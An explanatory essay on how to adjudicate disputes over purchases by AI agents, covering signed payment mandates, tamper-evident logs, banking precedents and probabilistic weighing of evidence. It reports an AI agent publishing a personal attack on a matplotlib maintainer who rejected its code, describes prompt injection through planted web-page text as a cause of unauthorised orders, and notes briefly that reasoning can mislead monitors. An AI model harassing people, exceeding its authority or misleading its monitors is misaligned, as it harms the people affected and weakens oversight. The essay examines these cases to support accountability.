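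In February 2026 the agent submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib. The project had labelled the request it was answering "Good first issue", according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer, closed the submission. The agent replied with a link to an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog that attacked him by name.

Shambaugh's series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* shows that the agent was active on GitHub for 59 continuous hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and that the article appeared 8 hours in. This is strong evidence that software produced most of this activity, since nobody stays at a keyboard for 59 hours. It is much weaker evidence that nobody gave the software an order, because a message saying "hit back at him" takes ten seconds to type and wouldn't appear on GitHub.

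About a week later, the operator issued a statement describing a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, submit fixes, schedule its own reminders and blog often, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. When it told them about a comment on its work, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

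One line of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator almost certainly left out a "not", because the line falls between denials of ordering the attack and of reading it first. An adjudicator should still ask the operator about the line before relying on it or dismissing it.

The operator also published SOUL.md, the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and "Don't stand down". But it also included an instruction not to be "an asshole", which the agent arguably broke by publishing the article. So the file could have supported either attacking Shambaugh or leaving him alone.

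It isn't clear who wrote the most combative lines. The file included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech had appeared. Shambaugh thinks some lines sound human, partly because of the spelling mistakes, while others look like AI writing. If the agent added "Don't stand down", the operator can hardly have authorised an attack through that line, though they had let the agent rewrite its own instructions.

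Several facts support the denial. The agent published an apology and didn't attack anyone else, which would be odd if its operator were using it to harass people. It also wrote in a later comment that its operator told it after the incident to stop arguing with maintainers. But in the same comment the agent claimed to have deployed itself, so Shambaugh rightly gives the comment little weight.

It is harder to explain why the agent kept running for six days after the article appeared, and the operator never gave a reason. By their own account, the agent told them that the article's link had drawn negative feedback, and they replied only "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their eventual apology, which begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too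 interested in the experiment to stop it.

Keeping the agent running afterwards would be callous, but it isn't evidence that the operator ordered the attack. People often fail to stop things they didn't start. The operator may have thought the agent's apology was enough, or not have understood how serious the article was. But an operator who had ordered the attack might also have kept the agent running.

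Outsiders can't verify the most important parts of the operator's account. The operator's messages to the agent are known only from that account, and Shambaugh notes that the whole statement, including SOUL.md, could be invented. The agent posted a version of the file that matches the operator's except for the last few lines, which are missing, but this is weak corroboration because the operator could post to the same blog. The operator had also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A court order to one provider might therefore produce only part of the record of its activity.

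The operator's denial that they ordered the attack seems more likely true than not, as Shambaugh himself believes, but denying that they authorised it is a bigger claim. They gave the agent a blog, told it to answer critics without asking, and arranged to read the results afterwards, so they had authorised it to publish without review, including replies to criticism. They probably hadn't authorised this article in the way that the person with the dial authorised cheating, because fixing bugs never required a personal attack. But they had passed up every chance to read the article before it was published, which is a good reason to hold them responsible for the harm.

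### Signs in the principal's behaviour

An adjudicator is unlikely to tell reliably from a principal's manner whether they are lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis found that people distinguish lies from truths correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Asking the principal to sign a promise of honesty at the top of the form, before they describe what happened, may not help either. A well-known 2012 paper reported that this reduced lying, but a 2020 study by the same team and others failed to replicate the effect, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data.

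What the principal did is more useful than how they seem, although every sign has an innocent reading too.

A user who complains within an hour of learning about the shirt was probably surprised by it, though a liar can complain that quickly too. A user who waits until the day after the return window closes looks more like someone who regrets the purchase, but they may have spent those weeks trying to get the shop to take the shirt back, or may not have opened their card statement. The delay should be measured from when the user saw the charge, not when the bank posted it.

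Wearing a shirt that an AI agent bought can legally bind the user, and it suggests that they wanted the shirt or at least came to accept it. But people also keep things because returning them is a nuisance or because someone else in the house opened the parcel. Recorded use of a digital purchase is even weaker evidence, because a subscription that renews automatically may log "use" every time an app updates in the background.

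Earlier approvals of similar purchases make it more likely that the user approved this one, but they may not show what the user wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or time pressure. A user who approved all of 40 earlier orders may have wanted them all, or may have stopped reading the requests. Approval of the disputed order counts for more if the user refused 10 of the 40, because they were evidently making choices. An adjudicator should also check whether the earlier approvals were separate decisions, because 62% of the users in Anthropic's data had at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

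Time spent on the approval screen seems like the most direct sign of whether the user read it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent more of that time not typing when they caught it (62% compared with 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate whether they had caught the defect.

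But those were programming tasks lasting several minutes. Two seconds may be plenty for "Buy this shirt for $30?", especially if the user had already decided to buy it. A long pause could mean careful reading or an interruption. The best comparison is with the same person's other approvals. In the experiment, people who took longer than usual for them also rated themselves as more thorough, while comparisons between different people revealed little. If a user normally takes six seconds to approve a purchase and approved this one in under one, their claim that they never read the request is much more believable.

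## What signatures and logs prove, and what they leave open

Payment companies want to make approvals harder to deny by attaching digital signatures to them. Suppose the shirt agent displays an order, the user taps "Approve", and the phone signs the order. If the user later denies approving it, the signature is evidence against them. The strength of that evidence depends on who controlled the key and who wrote the text that the phone signed.

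### Two kinds of non-repudiation

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The phone keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the exact text of the order. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the text. If someone changes the price from $28 to $82, the check fails, and in practice nobody can produce a signature that passes without the private key.

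Non-repudiation means that a party can't credibly deny an act. Surapani and colleagues distinguish two levels of it. Key-holder non-repudiation proves that the holder of a private key produced a signature, and existing technology provides this reliably. Intent non-repudiation would also prove that a person understood and intended the specific effect, which Surapani and colleagues call an open problem.

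A valid signature shows that something with access to the private key signed the text. It doesn't show that the user was holding the phone, that the screen displayed the same text, or that the user read it and understood what would follow. An adjudicator may have good evidence for each of these points, but it has to come from other sources.

Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography can't close this gap. A person approves a task, a model works out which actions would achieve it, and that reasoning "leaves no cryptographic record" connecting the approval to the actions. In the invoice case, the user could sign the request to summarise the inbox, the inbox agent could sign its request to the finance agent, and the finance agent could sign the payment. Every signature would be genuine, but none would show that the user wanted to pay a stranger. Signing the model's reasoning text as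 well would prove only that the model produced it.

Cryptography can enforce a limit once somebody has written it in a form that software can check. Surapani and colleagues describe tokens, called Biscuits, that let each agent in a chain narrow its permissions but never widen them. If the inbox agent's token had included the read-only limit, and the finance agent had needed a token derived from that one, the payment would have failed.

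They suggest two ways to bridge the gap. One is to ask a person before each consequential action, which works only if the person reads the request. The other is to prove formally that an action must fall within the original instruction. Software can easily prove that $28 is less than $30, but "reorder the usual" has no formal meaning until someone translates it, and the translation may be wrong.

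### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. It records what a user allows in signed mandates. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2, which has two types of mandate, each with an open and a closed state:

| Mandate | Who checks it | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The merchant | Conditions on the purchase, such as acceptable products and shops | One finished order, tied to the details the merchant signed |
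| Payment | The wallet or other company that supplies the payment details, the card network and the merchant's payment processor | Limits on the payment, such as a price range or budget | One amount, payee and payment method |

If the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs the checkout details. The agent then drafts the two closed mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model. The user sees the finished order and confirms it, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.

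If the user will be away, they approve open mandates instead. AP2's example is a request to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent has to restate its interpretation of the request, and the user confirms it on the trusted surface. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a matching offer, it drafts the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase fits the limits. The user has therefore approved the limits but not the purchase itself, which only the agent approved.

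Even the signature on a user's approval may not come from the user's key. AP2 lets the trusted surface sign with a credential that an outside issuer gave the user, but it also lets the agent's provider sign with its own key after obtaining the user's approval. In the second case, a valid signature proves that the provider's system signed a statement that the user approved, so anyone relying on it has to trust the provider, which may owe the user a refund.

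AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. It treats every agent as a potential attacker and leaves the checks to ordinary code at the merchant and payment companies. This is sensible, because an attacker who takes over an agent with a $30 mandate shouldn't be able to spend $3,000.

The claims about evidence in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) are less convincing. An earlier version described the user's signature on a cart as "non-repudiable proof of their intent", and the current documentation still lists proof of intent among its principles. Its section on disputes claims less, presenting verified mandates as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. The signature can't fully establish even that, because it doesn't show that the user looked at what they signed.

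### Mastercard, Visa and the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification developed with Google, describes a chain of up to three signed layers. A credential provider signs the first, which lasts about a year and links the user's card to a key on their device. The device key signs the second, which contains either a final order, valid for about 15 minutes, or a set of limits, valid for between 24 hours and 30 days. If the user has only set limits, the agent's key signs a third layer containing the final purchase, valid for about five minutes.

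Because the user's device signs the second layer, an adjudicator doesn't have to rely on the provider's key, as it would under AP2's second arrangement. Software can automatically enforce the amount, the payee and the merchant, but fields such as brand, colour and size are only informational. If a user asks for a medium blue shirt and the agent buys an extra-large red one, the purchase could pass the automatic checks. If the agent had included the word "blue" in the signed text, that would still help the user in a dispute.

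According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, an approved agent using the protocol signs its requests to a merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature to tell the agent apart from a malicious bot. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that both Visa's and Mastercard's protocols require agents to register their public keys.

Visa's agent also sends a field called "Agent Intent". VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that this field indicates whether the agent plans to retrieve product details or make a purchase. The name could mislead an adjudicator, since the field contains the agent's declared plan and not the user's wishes. But if the shirt agent declared a plan to retrieve product details and then placed an order, its plan probably changed during the visit, which would be a good reason to examine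 the shop's page for planted text. *Provable Authority* (2026) similarly contrasts AP2, which ties the user's authorisation to the contents of a transaction, with Visa's protocol, which authenticates the agent to the merchant.

Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence of it. He expects this evidence to improve dispute resolution. Fourez (2026), writing for Mastercard in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, goes further and promises an audit trail that lets everyone resolve a dispute "quickly and fairly". Neither Kaushik nor Fourez gives results from actual disputes, and both specifications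 leave dispute resolution out of scope.

### A mandate for the shirt

The user in the original example ruled out a purchase, so no mandate should exist. A merchant that required one would refuse the order. This would be an improvement over a saved card, which works whatever the user has said. But AP2 lets an agent use ordinary checkout when a merchant doesn't support mandates, so an agent with access to a saved card could still buy the shirt.

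A mandate could also exist when it shouldn't, or permit something the user didn't want:

| Stage | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The agent interprets the request | It overlooks "don't buy it", or planted text changes its task |
| The agent drafts the limits | It allows $300 instead of $30, or omits a condition |
| The screen displays the draft | The product title on the screen doesn't match the product code in the mandate |
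| Someone approves it | The user taps without reading, or the user's partner has the phone |
| A key signs it | A software fault lets the agent use the provider's key without the approval screen |
| The agent uses it | A mandate left over from an earlier task happens to cover today's order |
| The merchant checks the order | The shop has described a polyester shirt as cotton |

Every signature could be valid in all of these cases. The mismatch between title and code is easy to miss because AP2's rule for products compares item codes, while a person reading the screen would normally go by the title.

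Drafting is probably the most serious weakness. In AP2, the agent writes the contents of the mandate after deciding what the user wants, and the specification doesn't cover how it decides. Suppose the user types, "Get me a cotton shirt under $30 for Saturday, but check with me first." The agent drafts a mandate that allows any one of four product codes, from either of two shops, for up to $30 during the next week. Whether the shirt is cotton depends on whether the agent picked the right codes. The mandate omits the Saturday deadline and the request to check first. The user sees a summary with the right price and taps "Approve".

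A developer could define a new type of limit for the delivery date. But AP2 requires merchants to treat any limit they don't recognise as a failed check, so adding one could block the purchase or bring the user back to approve it. This rule is safe, but it gives developers a reason to leave out conditions that most shops don't support.

If the user later complains that the agent never checked with them, the mandate makes their true denial look false, because it contains signed permission to buy and doesn't mention checking first. An adjudicator who has only the mandate could easily mistake the agent's paraphrase for the user's instruction. The original message is the more useful record, because comparing the mandate with it would reveal the missing condition.

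A mandate can also remain valid after the user changes their mind. Suppose that last Monday the user approved buying one shirt for up to $30, but the agent found nothing suitable. Today they ask the same agent to look for shirts but not buy any, and it uses Monday's mandate to place an order. The user did sign that mandate, but they withdrew their permission before the agent acted. AP2 recommends short expiry dates and a way for users to manage active mandates, though many people would presumably forget that Monday's existed. Limiting each mandate to one use wouldn't help, because the agent hadn't used this one before.

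Mandates should still help with many disputes. If an agent spends $45 under a $30 mandate, the adjudicator can see that it exceeded its limit and doesn't need to work out why. If the user approved the exact shirt at $28 with a key on their own phone, a claim that they never saw the order is much harder to believe. Someone who has forgotten an order may drop the complaint when the bank shows them what they approved. This could be the biggest benefit, since honest mistakes seem to be common in ordinary card disputes.

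### What a hash chain can reveal

The original message is useful only if the adjudicator can trust that nobody has edited it. Many proposed logging systems use a hash chain for this. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one word produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. The provider calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

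*h*₁ = H(*e*₁), *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, *e*₂), *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, *e*₃)

Here is a log of the shirt order with three entries. Real fingerprints are much longer, and these are made up.

| Entry | Text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after someone deletes "Don't buy it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User: "Find a shirt under $30. Don't buy it." | 7c1 | 0e8 |
| 2 | Agent opens the shop's page | 4f9 | b36 |
| 3 | Agent orders a shirt for $28 | d20 | 51a |

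Deleting the ban from the first entry changes all three fingerprints. If an independent service stored "d20" on the day of the order, the adjudicator can recalculate the chain, get "51a" and conclude that someone has altered the log. But if only the provider kept a copy, it could replace all three fingerprints and present a consistent new chain.

The chain also can't show that a message is missing from the log or was recorded incorrectly in the first place. Suppose the user wrote "OK, buy the blue one" after the agent opened the page, but a fault kept that message out of the log. The three entries would still form a valid chain, and a user who falsely denied authorising the purchase would look honest. If the software had instead recorded the first message as "Find and buy a shirt under $30", the chain would preserve that false entry, and an honest user would seem to be lying.

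Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, propose a formal definition that deals with part of this problem. A *designation* D selects the actions that a system must account for, such as tool calls and file writes. The system provides *agent non-repudiation* if, for every action *x*ₖ that takes place with D(*x*ₖ) = 1, the log contains an entry *e*ₖ that ties together:

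- the identity of the agent that performed the action
- the inputs and outputs that the system observed at the time
- the action's position in the session

After the session, nobody, including the agent and its operator, can deny or alter any of these without a verifier rejecting the log and locating the altered entry.

Keita and Homan also require completeness, meaning that no designated action can take effect before the log contains its entry. The software that executes the shirt agent's tool calls would have to save the third entry before sending the order to the shop. Instructing the agent to log its own actions wouldn't be enough, because it could place the order and skip the entry.

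This should ensure that every order is recorded, but a system could meet the definition without recording every message from the user, since the examples of designated actions are all things that agents do. The property also stops a provider from denying that its agent placed the order, but in the shirt case nobody disputes that it did. It would be more useful to a user whose provider claimed that the agent had never visited the shop.

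Keita and Homan also give a probability bound for records of computer experiments. Let *R* be the record that the monitoring software made, and let *R*\* and *σ*\* be a record and signature that someone presents later. Then:

Pr[Verify(*R*\*, *σ*\*) = 1 and *R*\* ≠ *R*] ≤ *ε*(signature) + *ε*(hash)

The two terms on the right, the chances of forging a signature and of finding two texts with the same fingerprint, are both practically zero. But the bound covers only differences from what the software recorded, so it offers no protection if the software recorded the wrong thing. Keita and Homan acknowledge that a tampered operating system can deceive their own monitoring tool, and that a thief with the signing key could validate anything. They also require an independent party to hold that key, a condition that a provider signing its own logs wouldn't meet.

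*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, keeps the signing key in a protected part of the system called the kernel, so an agent can deny a signed entry only by claiming that someone compromised the kernel. That rule makes sense for software, but it would be a heavy burden for a bank's customer, who can't inspect the kernel and may not know what went wrong.

### True denials and mistaken records

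Bank customers have faced that burden since the early days of cash machines. In *Judd v. Citibank*, a New York case from 1980, a customer denied making $800 in withdrawals. The bank relied on its computer printouts and security procedures. The customer had a letter from her employer saying she had been at work. The judge believed her and ordered the bank to repay the money, although she couldn't explain how anyone else had obtained both her card and her code.

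In 1992 John Munden, a police constable in Cambridgeshire, complained to the Halifax, a British building society, about six withdrawals that he didn't recognise. The Halifax insisted that its systems were secure, and in 1994 a court convicted him of attempted fraud. An appeal court acquitted him in 1996, after the Halifax refused to let the defence's expert examine its systems.

That expert, the security researcher Ross Anderson, had already reported in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) that most cash-machine fraud exploited badly built or badly managed systems and didn't require breaking the encryption. One small institution had given all its customers the same PIN because of a programming error. Its log would have recorded a correct PIN whether the customer or a thief withdrew the money.

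Banks later moved to cards with chips, which produce a cryptographic code for each transaction. In 2010, Steven Murdoch, Saar Drimer, Anderson and Mike Bond showed that a thief could use a stolen chip card without knowing its PIN. The thief placed a small device between the card and the shop's terminal. The device signalled to the terminal that the card had accepted the PIN, whatever digits the thief typed, while the card processed the payment as one that needed no PIN. The receipt read "Verified by PIN". Criminals soon used a miniature version, and about 40 forged cards turned up in 2011.

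The chip's code was genuine in this attack. The mistake was to treat the terminal's message about the PIN as proof that the cardholder had typed it. An adjudicator could make the same mistake with a mandate signed by the provider. The cryptography would be sound, but the record of the user's approval would come from the provider's software.

A second attack used genuine codes from genuine cards. Each code depends partly on a number from the cash machine that is supposed to be unpredictable. In 2012, Bond, Murdoch, Anderson and two colleagues reported that some machines generated numbers that a thief could predict. A thief with a tampered shop terminal could therefore collect codes from a customer's card and use them at a cash machine later. The bank's log would contain a valid code from the right chip, for a withdrawal that the customer never made. The researchers had been investigating a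 complaint by a Maltese bank customer about withdrawals in Mallorca. The numbers in the log of the cash machine involved looked predictable, though this didn't prove that anyone had used the attack against him.

AP2 defends well against this kind of reuse when the user approves a finished order. The mandate then includes a fingerprint of the checkout details that the merchant signed, so nobody can attach the mandate to a different order. The defence is weaker for open mandates, as Monday's leftover permission shows, because the user approves them before any particular order exists.

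The Post Office Horizon scandal did far more damage. Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu ran for the British Post Office. When it showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible, and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. Dillon reports over 900 cases in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*.

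Computer Weekly describes a High Court case between the Post Office and 555 former subpostmasters over whether the Horizon system was reliable. In 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that bugs in the system could make accounts show shortfalls that didn't exist. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. A hash chain would have helped to expose later changes to stored records, but it would also have preserved a false balance caused by a bug.

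The subpostmasters had also approved many of the figures. They had to sign off their accounts at the end of each trading period, and Horizon gave them no option to dispute a shortfall while continuing to trade. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, admitted false accounting because she had signed off figures she knew were wrong, but denied stealing about £74,000. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and she went to prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions in 2021. An agent's approval screen is much less coercive, but if it offers only "Approve" and "Cancel", a tap on "Approve" is similarly poor evidence that the user agreed with every line.

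English law made it harder for subpostmasters to challenge the system. *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) describes a presumption that a computer producing evidence was working correctly at the relevant time. A defendant could rebut it with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence and failed to disclose much of it.

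The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on the presumption in January 2025, when it still applied in England and Wales. The consultation closed that April, and the law may have changed since. Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in law enforcement, told the ministry that the presumption was outdated, partly because courts now see evidence from AI systems whose outputs are uncertain.

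Computer Weekly reports that the ministry suggested treating general digital evidence, such as text messages, differently from evidence generated by software. That distinction would help in a dispute about an agent. The user's message "don't buy it" is ordinary correspondence, whereas a mandate is a model's interpretation of that message, so an adjudicator has much more reason to ask whether the software that produced the mandate was working properly.

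These cases count heavily against the promise that signed mandates will settle disputes quickly and fairly. Mandates can quickly settle whether an order fitted the signed limits, which is useful. But in the Horizon trials, everyone accepted that the system showed a shortfall and disagreed about how the figure got there, and a mandate doesn't show how its limits got there either. The comparison is imperfect because AP2 gives several parties signed records, while Horizon's evidence came mostly from one system. Those extra copies would help expose a changed price, but not a mistake in a mandate that every party had received.

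Adjudicators can't let a bare denial defeat every signature. It is fairer to ask the user for more explanation when the signature covers more of what they dispute. If a key on the user's own phone signed an order for the exact shirt in dispute at $28, the user should have to explain how that happened. If the provider's software wrote the limits on the purchase and the provider's key signed them, the provider should first have to produce the conversation those limits came from.

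## Combining the evidence and deciding what to record

Suppose the adjudicator in the shirt dispute has a signed mandate, the provider's log, the results of several reruns and the user's account. Each favours some explanations over others, but none is likely to identify the right one alone.

### What each finding changes

In this table, ↑ means a finding makes an explanation more likely, ↓ means it makes it less likely, and = means it makes little difference. "Regret or false memory" includes people who approved the order without reading it. The table omits cases where someone else used the account, which device and login records can sometimes reveal.

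| Finding | Misreading | Misalignment | Manipulation | Regret or false memory | False denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent used a valid credential | = | = | = | = | = |
| The complete log contains a ban on buying and no later approval | ↑ | ↑ | ↑ | ↓ | ↓ |
| A key on the user's phone signed the exact order | ↓ | ↓ | ↓ | ↑ | ↑ |
| The user approved the order much faster than they usually do | = | = | = | ↑ | ↓ |
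| The user complained the day after the return window closed | ↓ | ↓ | ↓ | ↑ | ↑ |
| Fresh readers disagree about what the instruction permits | ↑ | ↓ | = | = | = |
| Reruns stop buying when the investigator repeats the ban | ↑ | ↓ | = | = | = |
| Reruns keep buying despite several clear bans | ↓ | ↑ | ↑ | ↓ | ↓ |
| The agent's reasoning before the order noted that the user would object | ↓ | ↑ | = | ↓ | ↓ |
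| Reruns stop buying when the investigator removes a web page | ↓ | ↓ | ↑ | ↓ | ↓ |
| The user controls the page that caused the order | ↓ | ↓ | ↓ | ↓ | ↑ |
| Asked later, the agent says it misunderstood | = | = | = | = | = |

All the evidence a bank could check without the provider's help points the same way for misreading and misalignment, so telling them apart requires the original context, the reasoning text or reruns. Regret and false denial are also hard to tell apart, and the speed of the approval is fairly weak evidence for distinguishing them.

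### A worked example

The arrows show direction but not strength. A likelihood ratio measures strength by comparing how probable a finding is under two explanations. If a finding turns up in 90% of manipulation cases and 5% of misreading cases, the ratio is 18. Multiplying the odds before the finding by this ratio gives the odds after it.

The numbers in this example are invented. Before examining any evidence, an adjudicator gives misreading a probability of 40%, regret or false memory 25%, false denial 20%, manipulation 10% and misalignment 5%.

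The log shows that the agent opened an unfamiliar web page just before ordering the shirt. When an investigator reruns the agent without that page, it no longer orders the shirt. Suppose this result has a probability of 0.9 if the agent was manipulated and 0.05 under every other explanation. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives manipulation a weight of 10% × 0.9 = 9% and the other explanations a combined weight of 90% × 0.05 = 4.5%. The probability of manipulation therefore rises from 10% to 9 / (9 + 4.5), or about 67%.

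The adjudicator then learns that the user controls the page. Suppose that, given the rerun result, the probability of this is 0.8 under false denial and 0.02 under everything else. The rerun had lowered the probability of false denial to 7.4%, so its weight is now 7.4% × 0.8 = 5.9%, against 92.6% × 0.02 = 1.9% for the rest. Dividing 5.9% by the sum of the two weights gives false denial a probability of 76%.

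| Explanation | At the start | After the rerun | After learning who controls the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | 40% | 15% | 4% |
| Regret or false memory | 25% | 9% | 2% |
| False denial | 20% | 7% | 76% |
| Manipulation | 10% | 67% | 17% |
| Misalignment | 5% | 2% | Under 1% |

The 80% applies only to false deniers who get this rerun result. Among all people who falsely deny a purchase, perhaps only 5% control a page that their agent visited, because most haven't planted one. But removing a page wouldn't usually stop the order unless they had planted something on it, so most of the few who get this result did plant something. An adjudicator who mistakenly used 5% instead of 80% would put the probability of false denial at only 17%.

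The 0.02 could also be too low. If the page is the user's own blog, a stranger may have planted the text in a comment. If honest users in such cases controlled the page 20% of the time, the probability that the denial is false would be only 24%. The adjudicator should find out who wrote the text before relying on who owns the page.

### How much the starting probabilities matter

The next table changes one starting probability at a time, keeping the others in proportion and using the original likelihoods.

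| Starting assumption | Manipulation after the rerun | False denial after both findings |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 67% | 76% |
| False denial starts at 2% | 72% | 21% |
| False denial starts at 5% | 71% | 40% |
| False denial starts at 40% | 59% | 90% |
| Manipulation starts at 1% | 15% | 90% |
| Manipulation starts at 30% | 89% | 51% |

Given this evidence, a false denial is more likely than not only if its prior probability was above about 7%. Two careful adjudicators with different priors could therefore examine the same page and the same reruns and disagree about whether the user is lying.

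Nobody has good starting probabilities for agent disputes, and the chargeback surveys can't supply them. An adjudicator could try a range of plausible values. If the conclusion changes within that range, it would be better to look for more evidence, such as the page's edit history, than to argue whether 5% or 20% is right.

### What each mistake costs

In the example, the user's denial has a 55% chance of being true at the start, counting misreading, misalignment and manipulation. After both findings it has a 21% chance. Whether to refund the $30 depends on how bad each mistake would be:

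Refund if P(denial is true) × cost of refusing an honest user > P(denial is false) × cost of an undeserved refund

If refunding a dishonest user is as bad as refusing an honest one, the bank should refuse. If refusing an honest user is four times as bad, the bank should refund anyone whose denial has more than a 20% chance of being true, which narrowly includes this user. Closing their account for fraud would require much stronger evidence, because there is about a one in four chance that they didn't lie.

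The provider may leave an unsafe model in use if it mistakes misalignment for misreading, and may withdraw a useful model or pay for safeguards it doesn't need if it makes the opposite mistake. A refund fixes neither problem, so the provider shouldn't stop investigating just because the question of who pays for the shirt is settled. Even a 5% chance of misalignment could justify an investigation if the same model is handling other people's bank accounts.

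### How refund rules change what people report

The refund rule also affects the starting probabilities. Suppose 200 of 1,000 disputes are false denials, as in the example, and the bank then announces that it will refund anyone who says their agent acted without permission. If this attracts another 400 false denials, they now make up 600 of 1,400 disputes, or 43%. Given the same two findings about the web page, the probability of a false denial would then be 91% instead of 76%, so the bank would have more reason to doubt honest users even though they have done nothing differently.

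A strict rule causes the opposite problem because it could discourage more honest claims than dishonest ones. If users must prove that their agent exceeded its instructions, many honest users will fail because the provider holds the log, and others won't bother when only $30 is at stake. But someone planning a false claim can forge a chat before they complain.

It could also hide misalignment. The example implies 50 misalignment cases per 1,000 disputes. If nine in ten of those users gave up, the provider would hear about only five. The provider's own monitors might miss the rest, since Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 shows that a model's reasoning can mislead monitors too.

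A reasonable compromise would be to refund small claims without deciding who is right, limit how often one person can get such a refund, and fully investigate a random sample of claims. Investigating only large claims would be cheaper, but investigators would learn little about how agents behave when they spend $30.

Full investigations aren't practical for very small payments. Srivastava and Paul found a median payment of $0.007 in their data from AI agents, so a $1 human review would cost 143 times as much as the payment. At that price, running their fraud detectors would cost 7.2 times the value of the payments protected. With ten-cent reviews, it would still cost 1.3 times that value. With $1 reviews, the detectors would break even at a median payment of about $0.05.

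They conclude that when payments are this small, a person can't review each one, and can review an agent only after enough evidence has built up against it. A $30 shirt is well above the break-even point. But the $1 is an assumption, and would pay for a brief check at most. Rerunning an agent dozens of times and finding out who wrote a web page would cost far more, which is another reason to investigate a sample.

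### What the oversight record needs

Each finding in the evidence table depends on someone having kept the right record. Working backwards from the findings gives eight fields:

| Field | What to keep | Explanations it helps separate |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | Every message from the user, unedited and with times | Misreading, misalignment and manipulation from regret, false memory and false denial |
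| Structured limits as shown | The limits the agent drafted and the exact screen the user saw | Misreading by the agent that drafted the limits from regret |
| Approval event | What the user approved, which key signed it, and how long the screen was open | False denial from approval without reading, and both from use by another person |
| Full context | Everything the model received, with the source of each item | Manipulation from misreading, and a real approval from a forged one |
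| Model version | The exact model, its settings and the software around it | Misreading from misalignment, by allowing reruns |
| Tool calls | Every call and result, including failures, with the reasoning text before each call | Misreading from misalignment, and a second purchase from an accidental double charge |
| Environment snapshot | The pages, files, prices and permissions the agent encountered | Manipulation from the agent's own errors, and a stranger's planted text from the user's |
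| Task identifier | One code that links the instruction, the order and the payment | An order made for today's task from one made under an old permission |

Some of these fields may seem excessive for a shirt purchase, but omitting one can make others much less useful. For example, the user's original words show that they banned the purchase, but without the full context nobody can tell whether the model received the ban.

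*If we had a misalignment warning shot* considers a transcript of the messages and snapshots of the file system to be the minimum for rerunning what the agent did. These may not be enough if the agent used live websites, because the sites will have changed. An investigator could have another model simulate the missing responses, but a simulated shop might lack the detail that led the agent to place the order. Saving each page as the agent received it is safer. The provider also has to keep the old model available, because nobody can rerun it from its name alone.

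The record should include failed calls, because an agent that retries one can charge the user twice. In the traffic that Srivastava and Paul simulated from real payment data, about 20% of payments fail and agents retry 70% of those. In 65% of the retries, the agent doesn't reuse the code that marks the payment as a repeat, so the user pays twice. A user charged for two shirts may truthfully say that they authorised only one. Srivastava and Paul give each intended purchase a "request fingerprint", because the amount, service and timing can be the same whether the user wanted one item or two.

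### Connecting the records

The retailer, the bank and the provider could each keep excellent records and still be unable to match them to one another's. Luitel, who came up with the shirt example, had a similar problem when using data breach records to follow organisations over time. If an identifier changed or didn't match, one organisation's history was split into several incomplete ones.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, 2026) proposes that the provider sign a record linking the user's account, the agent and the task. In the example of an agent searching for a shirt, the record would allow 15 minutes of searching but would not let the agent buy anything or give another agent authority to buy. The user would approve these limits before the agent starts. The retailer and the payment service could then verify the record, and software would check each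 action against it.

Srivastava and Paul found an agent identifier on every settled payment but a session identifier on only 0.47% of them, so current records show which agent paid but almost never which session the payment belonged to. Even a session identifier might not show which instruction led to a payment, because a user can ask for a shirt, a hotel and a refund in one session. The same random task code should appear on the instruction, the order and the payment. The code shouldn't reveal anything about the task, because the shop doesn't need to know what else the user asked for.

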